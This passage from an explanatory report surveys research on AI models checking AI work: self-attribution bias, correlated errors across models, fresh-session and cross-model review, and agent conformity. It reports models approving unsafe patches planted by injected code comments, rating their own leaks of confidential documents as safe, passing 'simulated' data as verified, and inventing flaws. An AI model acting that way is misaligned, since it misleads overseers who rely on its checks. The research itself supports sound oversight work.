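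(0.319 × 0.9025) / (0.319 × 0.9025 + 0.681 × 0.386) ≈ 0.52

For 1,000 solutions, these rates produce the following numbers, if the few checks without a usable result are ignored.

| First complete solution | Check finds no error | Check finds an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 288 | 31 | 319 |
| Wrong | 263 | 418 | 681 |
| All | 551 | 449 | 1,000 |

The agents passed a much smaller share of the wrong solutions than of the correct ones, but there were so many wrong solutions that they made up about half of those passed. Reported errors were much more reliable than passes, since about 93% of the solutions in which agents reported an error were wrong.

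The checks were still useful, because a pass raised the chance that a solution was correct from 32% to 52%. If an agent got 80% of its solutions right and checked them equally well, 90% of the solutions it passed would be correct.

However, agents that are right more often may detect a smaller share of their own errors. The four agents that were right most often at first, in 41% to 49% of cases, detected 49% to 58% of their errors, while the other six detected 63% to 72%. This is likely because strong agents make most of their errors on hard tasks, where their checks are also more likely to fail. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed its own work, the work was correct 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. GPT-5.5 did better because it made fewer errors to begin with, even though it detected a smaller share of them.

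Training can improve these checks. Luo and colleagues had each of three smaller models produce a complete solution, then had a stronger model take over to check and repair it. They trained each smaller model on the stronger model's part of the successful attempts. The share of tasks that the smaller models solved rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. Training them on attempts that the stronger model made from start to finish helped less, perhaps because those attempts contained few of the mistakes that the smaller models make.

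### The same action in two places

A pilot who has just set a switch may answer the checklist item from memory instead of looking at the switch. Models have a similar problem when they check code they have just written, because the code is already part of the conversation they are continuing. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how this affects models' judgement.

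Self-attribution bias is the tendency of a model to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In a study of this bias, ten models rated proposed code changes, called patches, and other actions such as forwarding confidential emails. In one version, the model wrote a patch and rated it in the same reply. In another, the patch appeared in the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. For comparison, the model rated the same patch in a fresh context, where the patch was part of the user's message.

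The bias made the models worse at separating good code from bad. Comparing the ratings of one patch that passed its tests and one that failed, the model rated the working patch higher in 99% of such pairs when it rated in a fresh context (counting ties as half). This fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous reply and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. The ratings rose mainly for the patches that failed, which are the ones a check most needs to catch.

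Khullar and colleagues also planted comments in code to trick models into writing insecure patches. When this worked, they asked the same model whether to approve the patch. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented it as their own. At that ratio, an m of 4% in a fresh context would be 20% in the original conversation.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when the leak was its own action. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

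A developer testing a monitor could easily miss this problem. In one test, researchers placed another model's patch in the conversation as if the monitor had written it, and the monitor still ranked 99% of pairs correctly. The bias appeared mostly when the model had produced the work itself, so a test on a fixed set of examples would make reviewing in the same conversation look safe. The experiments used short conversations and models released in 2024 and 2025, and the effect may differ in long sessions or newer models.

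In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Fourteen models that were not trained to reason at length were, on average, 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply.

The two studies may have reached different results because the models in Khullar's experiment had to give a rating, whereas those in Tsui's could simply carry on. In Tsui's experiment, adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the gap. The models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it until something prompted them, as a checklist challenge prompts a pilot to look again.

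### Authorship labels and self-preference

Telling a model that it wrote a patch has little effect on its rating of the patch. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues told models that the patch was their own, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. The average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias either.

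Labels may matter somewhat more where quality is a matter of taste. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ideas that models had chosen from a fixed list. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than sets labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had chosen them. That is about 7% of the scale's range, compared with 5% for half a point in ten, so the two studies' results are similar.

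Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output over that of other models. Some of what researchers have measured as self-preference is probably just poor judgement. A judge model that answers a hard question wrongly may also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and may choose its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judges' wrong answers with another model's wrong answers to the same questions, and the judges often favoured those too. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

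A model can pass its own wrong answer because it favours its own work or because it doesn't know the answer is wrong. Both are misses for the person relying on the check, but hiding who wrote the answer can help only with favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. A model with a mistaken medical belief will probably include it in its answer and then agree with it when checking, even without knowing who wrote the answer.

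Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference in unlabelled selections after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. This analysis excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Their task had no right answers, so it couldn't test whether a model repeats its own factual mistakes.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

An easy way to avoid self-attribution bias is to open a new session and paste in the finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

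| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The first version of the study reported that a fresh session with only the finished work beat all three alternatives. Song later found that, in one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the problem descriptions also appeared in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have been the model's own output. Song couldn't confirm the run's origin. Without it, the fresh session's advantage over a single same-session review is no longer significant (p = 0.26, compared with p = 0.043 when the run is included).

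Reviewing in a fresh session still has a significant advantage over a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). But the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, which may also have affected the scores. A fresh session still looks like the better choice for a developer who wants to pay for another review.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the large effect of self-attribution bias. Song's experiment used planted errors, so the conversation contained no reasoning that had led the model to make them. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was strongest for mistakes the model had made itself. A fresh session might therefore help more with natural errors than it did with planted ones, though Song's experiment can't confirm this.

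Both kinds of single review missed more than 70% of the planted errors, but some of those misses were due to chance. In a later study, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song reports that two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of planted errors. If the two reviews had missed errors independently, they would have found about 47%. A second review by the same model can therefore catch a fair number of additional errors, at least planted ones, because the model doesn't notice exactly the same things each time.

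Experiments with working agents also support checking in a fresh context, though they changed the model too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested seven coding models on tasks from Terminal-Bench. When an agent tried to finish, some versions of the software told it to check its work first. This raised the share of tasks solved by 0.7 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the wording and timing, though one model lost almost 11 points under one version. A separate critic in a fresh context raised the share by 5.9 to 9.5 points. Because the critic was a different model from all seven agents, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the fresh context.

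The critics that saw both the agent's changes and a record of its work did better on these tasks than those that saw only the changes. On a second set of coding tasks, neither group did consistently better. Reading how the work was done may therefore be less of a problem for a critic than continuing the conversation as the agent that did it.

A fresh context removes the agent's own replies from the conversation, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge. If it wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year, a new copy will probably approve a date function that counts 2100 as one.

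Tsui tested how much a change of context helps models catch natural errors. Mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers were presented to them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes, which were in mathematics and factual claims. The mistakes were probably harder to notice than average, because the models had already failed to correct them once.

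## When a different model does the checking

A developer worried about shared gaps in knowledge can use another company's model as the checker. That model was trained differently, so it may know that 2100 is not a leap year even if the first model doesn't. But Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately, and their programs still failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, which would give them more in common than the students had.

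### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair, they looked only at the questions that both models got wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard with 71 models, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, pairs agreed 42% of the time. Random agreement there would be about 13%, because most questions had ten options.

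These baselines assume that every wrong option is equally tempting. If a question has one plausible wrong answer and two absurd ones, two models can easily agree on the plausible one even if their training had nothing in common. Some of the agreement above chance therefore comes from the questions. This doesn't help someone relying on the check, since tempting errors are the ones a second model should catch.

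Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Sharing a basic architecture added another 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, the regression also predicts about 13 points more agreement if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, six times the effect of sharing a company. The same difference adds only 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

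Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Newer models show the same pattern in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

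### A similarity score that allows for accuracy

Two very good models will agree on most questions just because both are usually right. To find out whether they are more alike than that, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a score called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

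A model gives each option a probability. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has k options, it is

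a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong option.

A CAPA score of 0 means two models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree completely. Suppose two models agree on 85% of four-option questions. If each is right 90% of the time, independent models would agree on 81%, and CAPA is 0.20. If each is right half the time, independent models would agree on 33%, and CAPA is 0.78, because the two models must share many wrong answers to agree so often.

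Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, where it got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

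The link between a model's similarity to the judge and its marks remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. Adjusting mattered because similar models also tend to be more accurate, so the judges might have been rewarding better answers. The researchers point out that the link doesn't prove similarity causes the higher marks. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable way to do so.

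They also found that the more capable of 130 models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so varying difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

### Current models and coding agents

The trend has continued in models released since. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses, where the right choice was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. At that level, when one model is wrong, each of the others has about a 60% chance of also being wrong, compared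 with about 8% if their errors were independent.

Three Gemini models, all from Google, had a correlation of only 0.42 on the same pairs. They were also less accurate, so the lower correlation doesn't mean using one company's models is safer. Across all six models, pairs of models from different companies had about the same correlation as pairs from the same company (0.42 and 0.40).

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 2% of the pairs, every judge that chooses correctly on those pairs will be marked wrong. For a judge marked wrong on 8% of all pairs, those bad labels would account for a quarter of its errors. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the answers barely changed the correlation among older, weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on about a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels would affect their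 results less.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a small benefit from using models from different companies among 15 current models. On a mixed set of questions, the error correlation was 0.53 within a company's model family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. In a larger pool of 67 models from 21 families, every model failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, so choosing among their answers could not have given a correct one for those problems.

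Chen also proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group will fail. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and every pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as it would be if their errors were independent. Every failure might involve exactly two models, so that all three are never wrong together. Or all three might be wrong on a quarter of the items, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. A developer who adds a second checker therefore has to count the items on which the doer and both checkers fail.

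Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original missile-interceptor specification to five agent systems running 23 models, and had each model write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the tests, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently.

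Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

| Pairs of programs that each failed at least once | Same agent system | Different agent systems |
|---|---|---|
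| Failed on exactly the same tests | 34 of 52 (65%) | 87 of 158 (55%) |
| Overlapped no more than chance | 6 of 52 (12%) | 50 of 158 (32%) |

Two programs were much more likely to have unrelated failures when they came from different agent systems, but more than half of these mixed pairs still failed on the same tests. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. The experiment covers only one small program, and Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and language once.

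Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* describes a 2026 test in which three agents, each running a different company's model, decided how real events had turned out. Combining their answers raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, but the gain would have been about 9 points if their errors had been independent. When one agent was wrong, the others were often wrong too, typically because the search results were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

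### From shared answers to missed errors

Agreement on wrong answers is not a miss rate. Suppose a checker answers the question itself and passes the doer's answer only if the two match. It misses an error if it is also wrong and has chosen the same wrong answer, so

m = P(checker also wrong, given that the doer is wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

Kim and colleagues' 60% is an estimate of the second factor alone. At 60%, m is 30% if the checker is also wrong on half of the cases the doer gets wrong, and 6% if it is wrong on a tenth of them. A better checker can miss less even if it agrees with the doer on more of their shared errors. If agreement rises to 80% but the checker is wrong on only a quarter of the doer's errors, m is 20%, compared with 30% in the first case.

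Many checkers read the doer's solution and look for a fault instead of answering the question themselves. Finding a fault can be much easier than working out the answer. For example, you can check a completed Sudoku in a minute, however long it took to solve.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker may be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones its doer tends to make. The checker's miss rate therefore has to be measured in real checks of that doer's mistakes.

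Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, came closer to measuring this. They had open models of up to 72 billion parameters check solutions to problems in logic, maths, science and general knowledge. Each model checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. The researchers defined the gain from a check as the share of accepted solutions that were correct, minus the doer's accuracy. In the earlier example of the 1,000 functions, the gain would be 13.5 percentage points, from 80% to 93.5%.

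Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family than the doer, and smallest when a model checked its own work. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the doer's, the more wrong solutions it accepted. More accurate models accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

However, when a strong model checks work from other families, it is often checking weaker models, which leave more errors and probably more obvious ones. Part of the apparent benefit of using a different family may come from this difference in strength.

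*Verification Mirage* (2026) addresses that problem with a comparison that the tests of Claude Code and Codex lacked. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each checker judged the same wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how convincing each model's errors were. Checkers still had consistently higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when it was their own.

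This result is the clearest evidence that changing the model removes some blind spots, because neither self-attribution in the conversation nor a difference in strength can easily explain it. It doesn't show how many blind spots remain, and results on medical images may not predict results on code well.

### One outside review or two

A developer who can pay for two reviews has to decide whether both should come from the same model. Song tested this in the October 2026 study that also supplied the figure for two fresh reviews by one model. The study used the same 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Claude itself reviewed the work in some of the 900 sessions, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in the others.

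| Two reviews, each in a fresh session | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The 14-point difference is statistically significant. Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 in common, for a total of 85. If the two had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96, so they still tended to miss the same ones. Adding a third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only to 58.0%.

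But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces of work where every session succeeded, they found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for Claude and GPT-5.4 together. That difference of 4.1 percentage points is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with the mixed pair doing anywhere from 2 points worse to 10 points better. Most of the improvement over two Claude reviews could therefore have come from using GPT-5.4, whether or not it missed different errors from Claude.

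The study is a single-author preprint, and Song acknowledges gaps in its records. The raw output of the Claude reviews no longer exists, and nobody checked by hand whether the matching program had credited the right errors. That program compared each review with descriptions in Korean, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. GPT-5.4 also ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and there is no record of which folder that was.

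The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the 56.7% comes from one of the better combinations of sessions. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. Every mixed pair did better than every Claude pair, but the combinations reuse the same few runs.

The errors were also planted, so the experiment can't show how well an outside model finds the mistakes that Claude makes without noticing.

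### Diversity against capability

To separate the two explanations, researchers could have Claude and GPT-5.4 each produce work and then review both sets. If diversity explains the benefit, Claude's reviews should improve GPT-5.4's work as much as GPT-5.4's reviews improve Claude's. If GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, it should do better than Claude on both sets. Song's experiment included only work by Claude.

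*Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics, shows why a checker needs to be both different from the model it checks and good at checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own answers than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, which looks like a blind spot for its own work. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors were apparently hard for both models to find. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker of the three, could not identify the errors in the stronger models' answers, so being a different model helped it little.

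A weak checker can also be independent in an unhelpful way. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five small open models. Suppose one leading model makes a choice, a second model chooses separately, and any disagreement counts as an objection. The average accuracies (89% for the leading models and 66% for the small ones) and the correlations give roughly these rates:

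| Second model | Miss rate m | False-alarm rate f | J = 1 − m − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another company | 48% | 6% | 0.45 |
| Small open model | 43% | 33% | 0.24 |

The small model misses slightly fewer errors, but it wrongly flags a third of the correct choices. Its errors are nearly independent of the first model's, largely because it makes so many that the first model doesn't.

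Combining both kinds of model in a vote had mixed results. On the same set of responses, a vote among the three strongest models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a larger group that included the small models. On a second set, about safety, the larger group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The leading models had little advantage in accuracy there, so adding weaker ones did less harm.

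Using different models is most likely to help when they are about equally good. Chen found that, at matched quality, a group of different models with weakly correlated errors beat repeated answers from a single model.

Whether two models are equally good checkers depends on the task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check whether agents' work met specific requirements that people had already assessed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best checker of research reports, with an average accuracy of 94.7% across met and unmet requirements, against 91.4% for GPT-5.4. On records of coding agents at work, GPT-5.4 was best with 89.4%, against 86.5% for Gemini, so choosing between the two for code checking based on the research-report scores would have meant picking the weaker one.

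The November 2026 fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* suggests choosing a checker by measuring how much its errors overlap with those of the model it checks, rather than by which company made it. The two different models with the most similar errors were Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Letting a second stage give the final verdict improved accuracy by 10 points where its errors overlapped least with those of the judge it replaced, and by 3 points where they overlapped most. The experiment compared only six arrangements, but a developer can measure the same overlap on a small set of tasks with known answers before choosing a checker.

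## When AI checkers defer to other agents

A developer who has measured how much two models' errors overlap still has to decide what the checker reads, because a checker that would catch an error when working alone may pass it after seeing that another agent is confident or that several agents agree. The flight engineer at Tenerife similarly deferred to the captain.

As in a flight crew, the agent doing the checking has to detect the error, report it and insist if another agent disagrees, and the agent doing the task has to act on the objection. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended. The agents never mentioned that evidence in 41 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and acted on it in seven. One verifying agent noted that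 the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Those 19 runs most resemble a first officer staying silent, but we can't tell from the record whether an agent deferred or just failed to draw the obvious conclusion. An AI model classified the runs, and the researchers report checking only 11 of them by hand to see where the error began. The sample also excludes every run in which a timely objection prevented a failure. To isolate deference, researchers have to keep the evidence fixed and change only the other agents' apparent conclusions.

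### Giving up a correct answer

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then read short replies from six simulated colleagues, such as "I go with (B)", and answered again. The replies gave no reasons, so the only new information was which answer each colleague had chosen.

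When three of six colleagues were right and the other three chose different wrong answers, the models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the rate rose to 62.9%. This rate varied widely between models. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18% of its correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 96%.

Six correct colleagues raised the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. This benefit was smaller than the harm from six wrong colleagues, probably in part because the questions a model gets wrong are harder.

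A checker that changes its answer because six others disagree no longer adds independent evidence, though deferring can be sensible if the others are usually right. The models' wrong answers also became more alike, which makes errors harder to spot by comparing answers. When all six colleagues agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched 56.8% of their own wrong answers to it.

An assigned rank had a smaller effect. When one colleague in a divided group had a title such as "team leader", agents abandoned 20.6% of their correct answers, compared with 15.6% without the title. They also corrected a slightly smaller share of their errors.

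Authority can have more influence when it comes with apparent permission to act. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) describes experiments in which agents decide whether to take a protected action based on a claim. Verified, delegated authority made Claude choose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim was false, and the increase was about the same when the claim was true. The authority therefore made Claude rely more on the claim without helping it tell true claims from false ones. In another experiment, Claude never acted on false claims, with or without information about the message's origin, so the effect depends on the setup.

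### Why similar behaviour may have a different cause

A first officer who challenges a captain may worry about damaging their career or having an unpleasant flight. An AI agent has no career to protect, and much of what looks like deference in its behavior can happen without another speaker.

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with six open models but removed the colleagues. They inserted six lines stating a wrong answer, with or without a source, between a model's first and second answers.

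| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same line, attributed to numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same line, attributed to a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The expert panel raised the rate by 69 points over a simple request to double-check, and the repeated text alone accounts for 56 of those points. The wrong answer was the model's highest-ranked wrong option, but a randomly chosen one still produced a rate of 60.7%. Removing a captain's title from a message may therefore do little if the checker can still read the captain's answer.

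Social labels can still change the result, even when they give no information about who is right. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer given by all seven other participants. The models adopted it in 13.3% of trials without labels, 16.4% when the others belonged to the model's own "Group Blue", and 4.2% when they belonged to "Group Green".

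People find it much easier to resist a wrong majority if one other person dissents. In Solomon Asch's experiments, a single correct ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, a correct ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference. So adding one more honest agent to a group may not encourage the others to object.

Models sometimes respond as if they had a reputation to protect. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether to display an apple or a banana, a choice with no correct answer. Five of the models followed their teammates more often when told that the vote would affect later evaluations. Putting names on the ballots hardly changed GPT-5.1's votes, but the prospect of evaluation changed them a lot. The models may have learned this pattern from human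 writing. The experiment suggests that developers can create pressure to conform just by how they describe the team, but it doesn't show that models would abandon a known fact under that pressure.

Asking a checker why it agreed may not reveal any of this. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels such as "expert" changed models' verdicts, but the models' written justifications never mentioned the labels.

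Most of the conformity experiments used small models and simulated colleagues, so the conformity rates they found may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. The experiments are better evidence of what can influence a checker than of how often checkers are influenced.

### Earlier verdicts and debates

A checker may see another checker's verdict because the software keeps a record of earlier reviews. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of seeing an earlier verdict, using messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. There were three categories, and an earlier model had put 222 of the messages in the wrong one. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong category for 66% of them when it judged alone, and for 82% when it also saw the earlier verdict and a note that this was a repeat review. The share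 it put in the right category fell from 22% to 11%.

GPT-4.1 already had a high miss rate m when it judged alone, presumably because the messages were hard to classify. Showing it the earlier verdict made the check a primed one, like the nurse's, and raised m further.

The researchers also attached random low scores to 20 fixed texts, which eight models then rated from 0 to 5. The models' own ratings fell by about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. Checkers may be harder to influence when the work gives them something definite to examine. But all the attached scores were below the pass mark, so the test doesn't show whether a high score would make a checker too lenient.

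In a debate, agents see one another's reasons as well as their verdicts, and then revise their answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) that this sometimes lowered accuracy, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. One group of judges in *SLMJury* (2026) was made up of three copies of the small model Qwen3-4B. When they disagreed at first, a correct judge gave way to wrong arguments in 35% to 40% of cases. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.8% for a single judge to 87.0% after debate. Some of these judges may have been persuaded by the wrong arguments rather than yielding to a majority.

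Debate can also produce false confidence. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which seven agents discussed whether spiders approach people. Four started with the right answer, but after three rounds the group had agreed on the wrong one. The first agent went from 63% confidence in the right answer to 80% confidence in the wrong one, although no agent had gathered any new evidence.

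### When the doer ignores a correct objection

A checker can resist this pressure and still achieve nothing if the doer doesn't change the work. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 4,181 competition maths problems. In one, a pipeline, a reviewer advised the agent solving the problem, which could ignore the advice. In the other, a shared discussion, three agents worked on one answer and all had to approve it.

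| Result | Reviewer pipeline | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Useful objections that changed the answer | 34% | 94% |
| Correct answers kept after a false objection | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85% | 89% |

The pipeline had the more reliable reviewer but solved fewer problems. Its solver ignored most good advice, though this also protected it from bad advice. The approval rule explains part of the difference, because an agent in the shared discussion can delay the answer by objecting.

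Yang and colleagues then required the pipeline's solver to acknowledge each criticism. Useful criticisms changed the answer even less often, 17.5% of the time, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The solver could acknowledge a criticism without acting on it, much as a pilot can say "checked" without looking. Putting the criticism into the solver's working context raised the share of problems solved to 86.3%.

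The earlier formula for the final error rate assumed that the doer fixes every error the checker catches. If the doer fixes only a share r of them, the rate becomes

p × [1 − (1 − m) × r] + (1 − p) × f × c

where f is the false-alarm rate and c is the chance that a false alarm makes the doer spoil correct work. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, reports all of these quantities for a small experiment. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 competition maths problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same answers, and the doer could revise each rejected answer once.

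| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Of those, fixed | Correct answers rejected | Of those, spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the doer | 41 of 48 | 9 | 18 of 52 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 12 | 1 of 52 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 52 |

The same-model reviewer missed the fewest errors but led to a lower final score than gpt-oss-20b, although the difference is not statistically significant. It also rejected 18 correct answers, about a third of the total. The doer ignored 15 of these rejections. If it had accepted all 18 and replaced each correct answer with a wrong one, its score would have dropped to 43, below its score with no review.

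Only some of the remaining errors came from the doer keeping its original answer. After the same-model reviewer correctly rejected 41 answers, the doer kept its wrong answer nine times and replaced it with a different wrong answer 23 times. In those 23 cases, the doer acted on the objection but still couldn't solve the problem. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found the same difficulty across four model families, where 53% to 94% of replacement answers were wrong.

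### Checkers that object too much

Developers might try to prevent deference by telling the checker to be critical, but it may then invent faults. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed a sound business argument ten times without asserting a flaw. When it also had saved notes from earlier requests for harsh criticism, it asserted a flaw every time. It called one step a straw man, though it had praised the same step without the notes.

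Even when a procedure is designed to produce disagreement, agents can accept false concerns or drop real ones. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system where a critic checks another agent's code review. In one case, the critic endorsed all of the reviewer's doubtful concerns and added another, and a judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another, the critic raised a real problem with code the reviewer had approved, but the exchange still ended in agreement.

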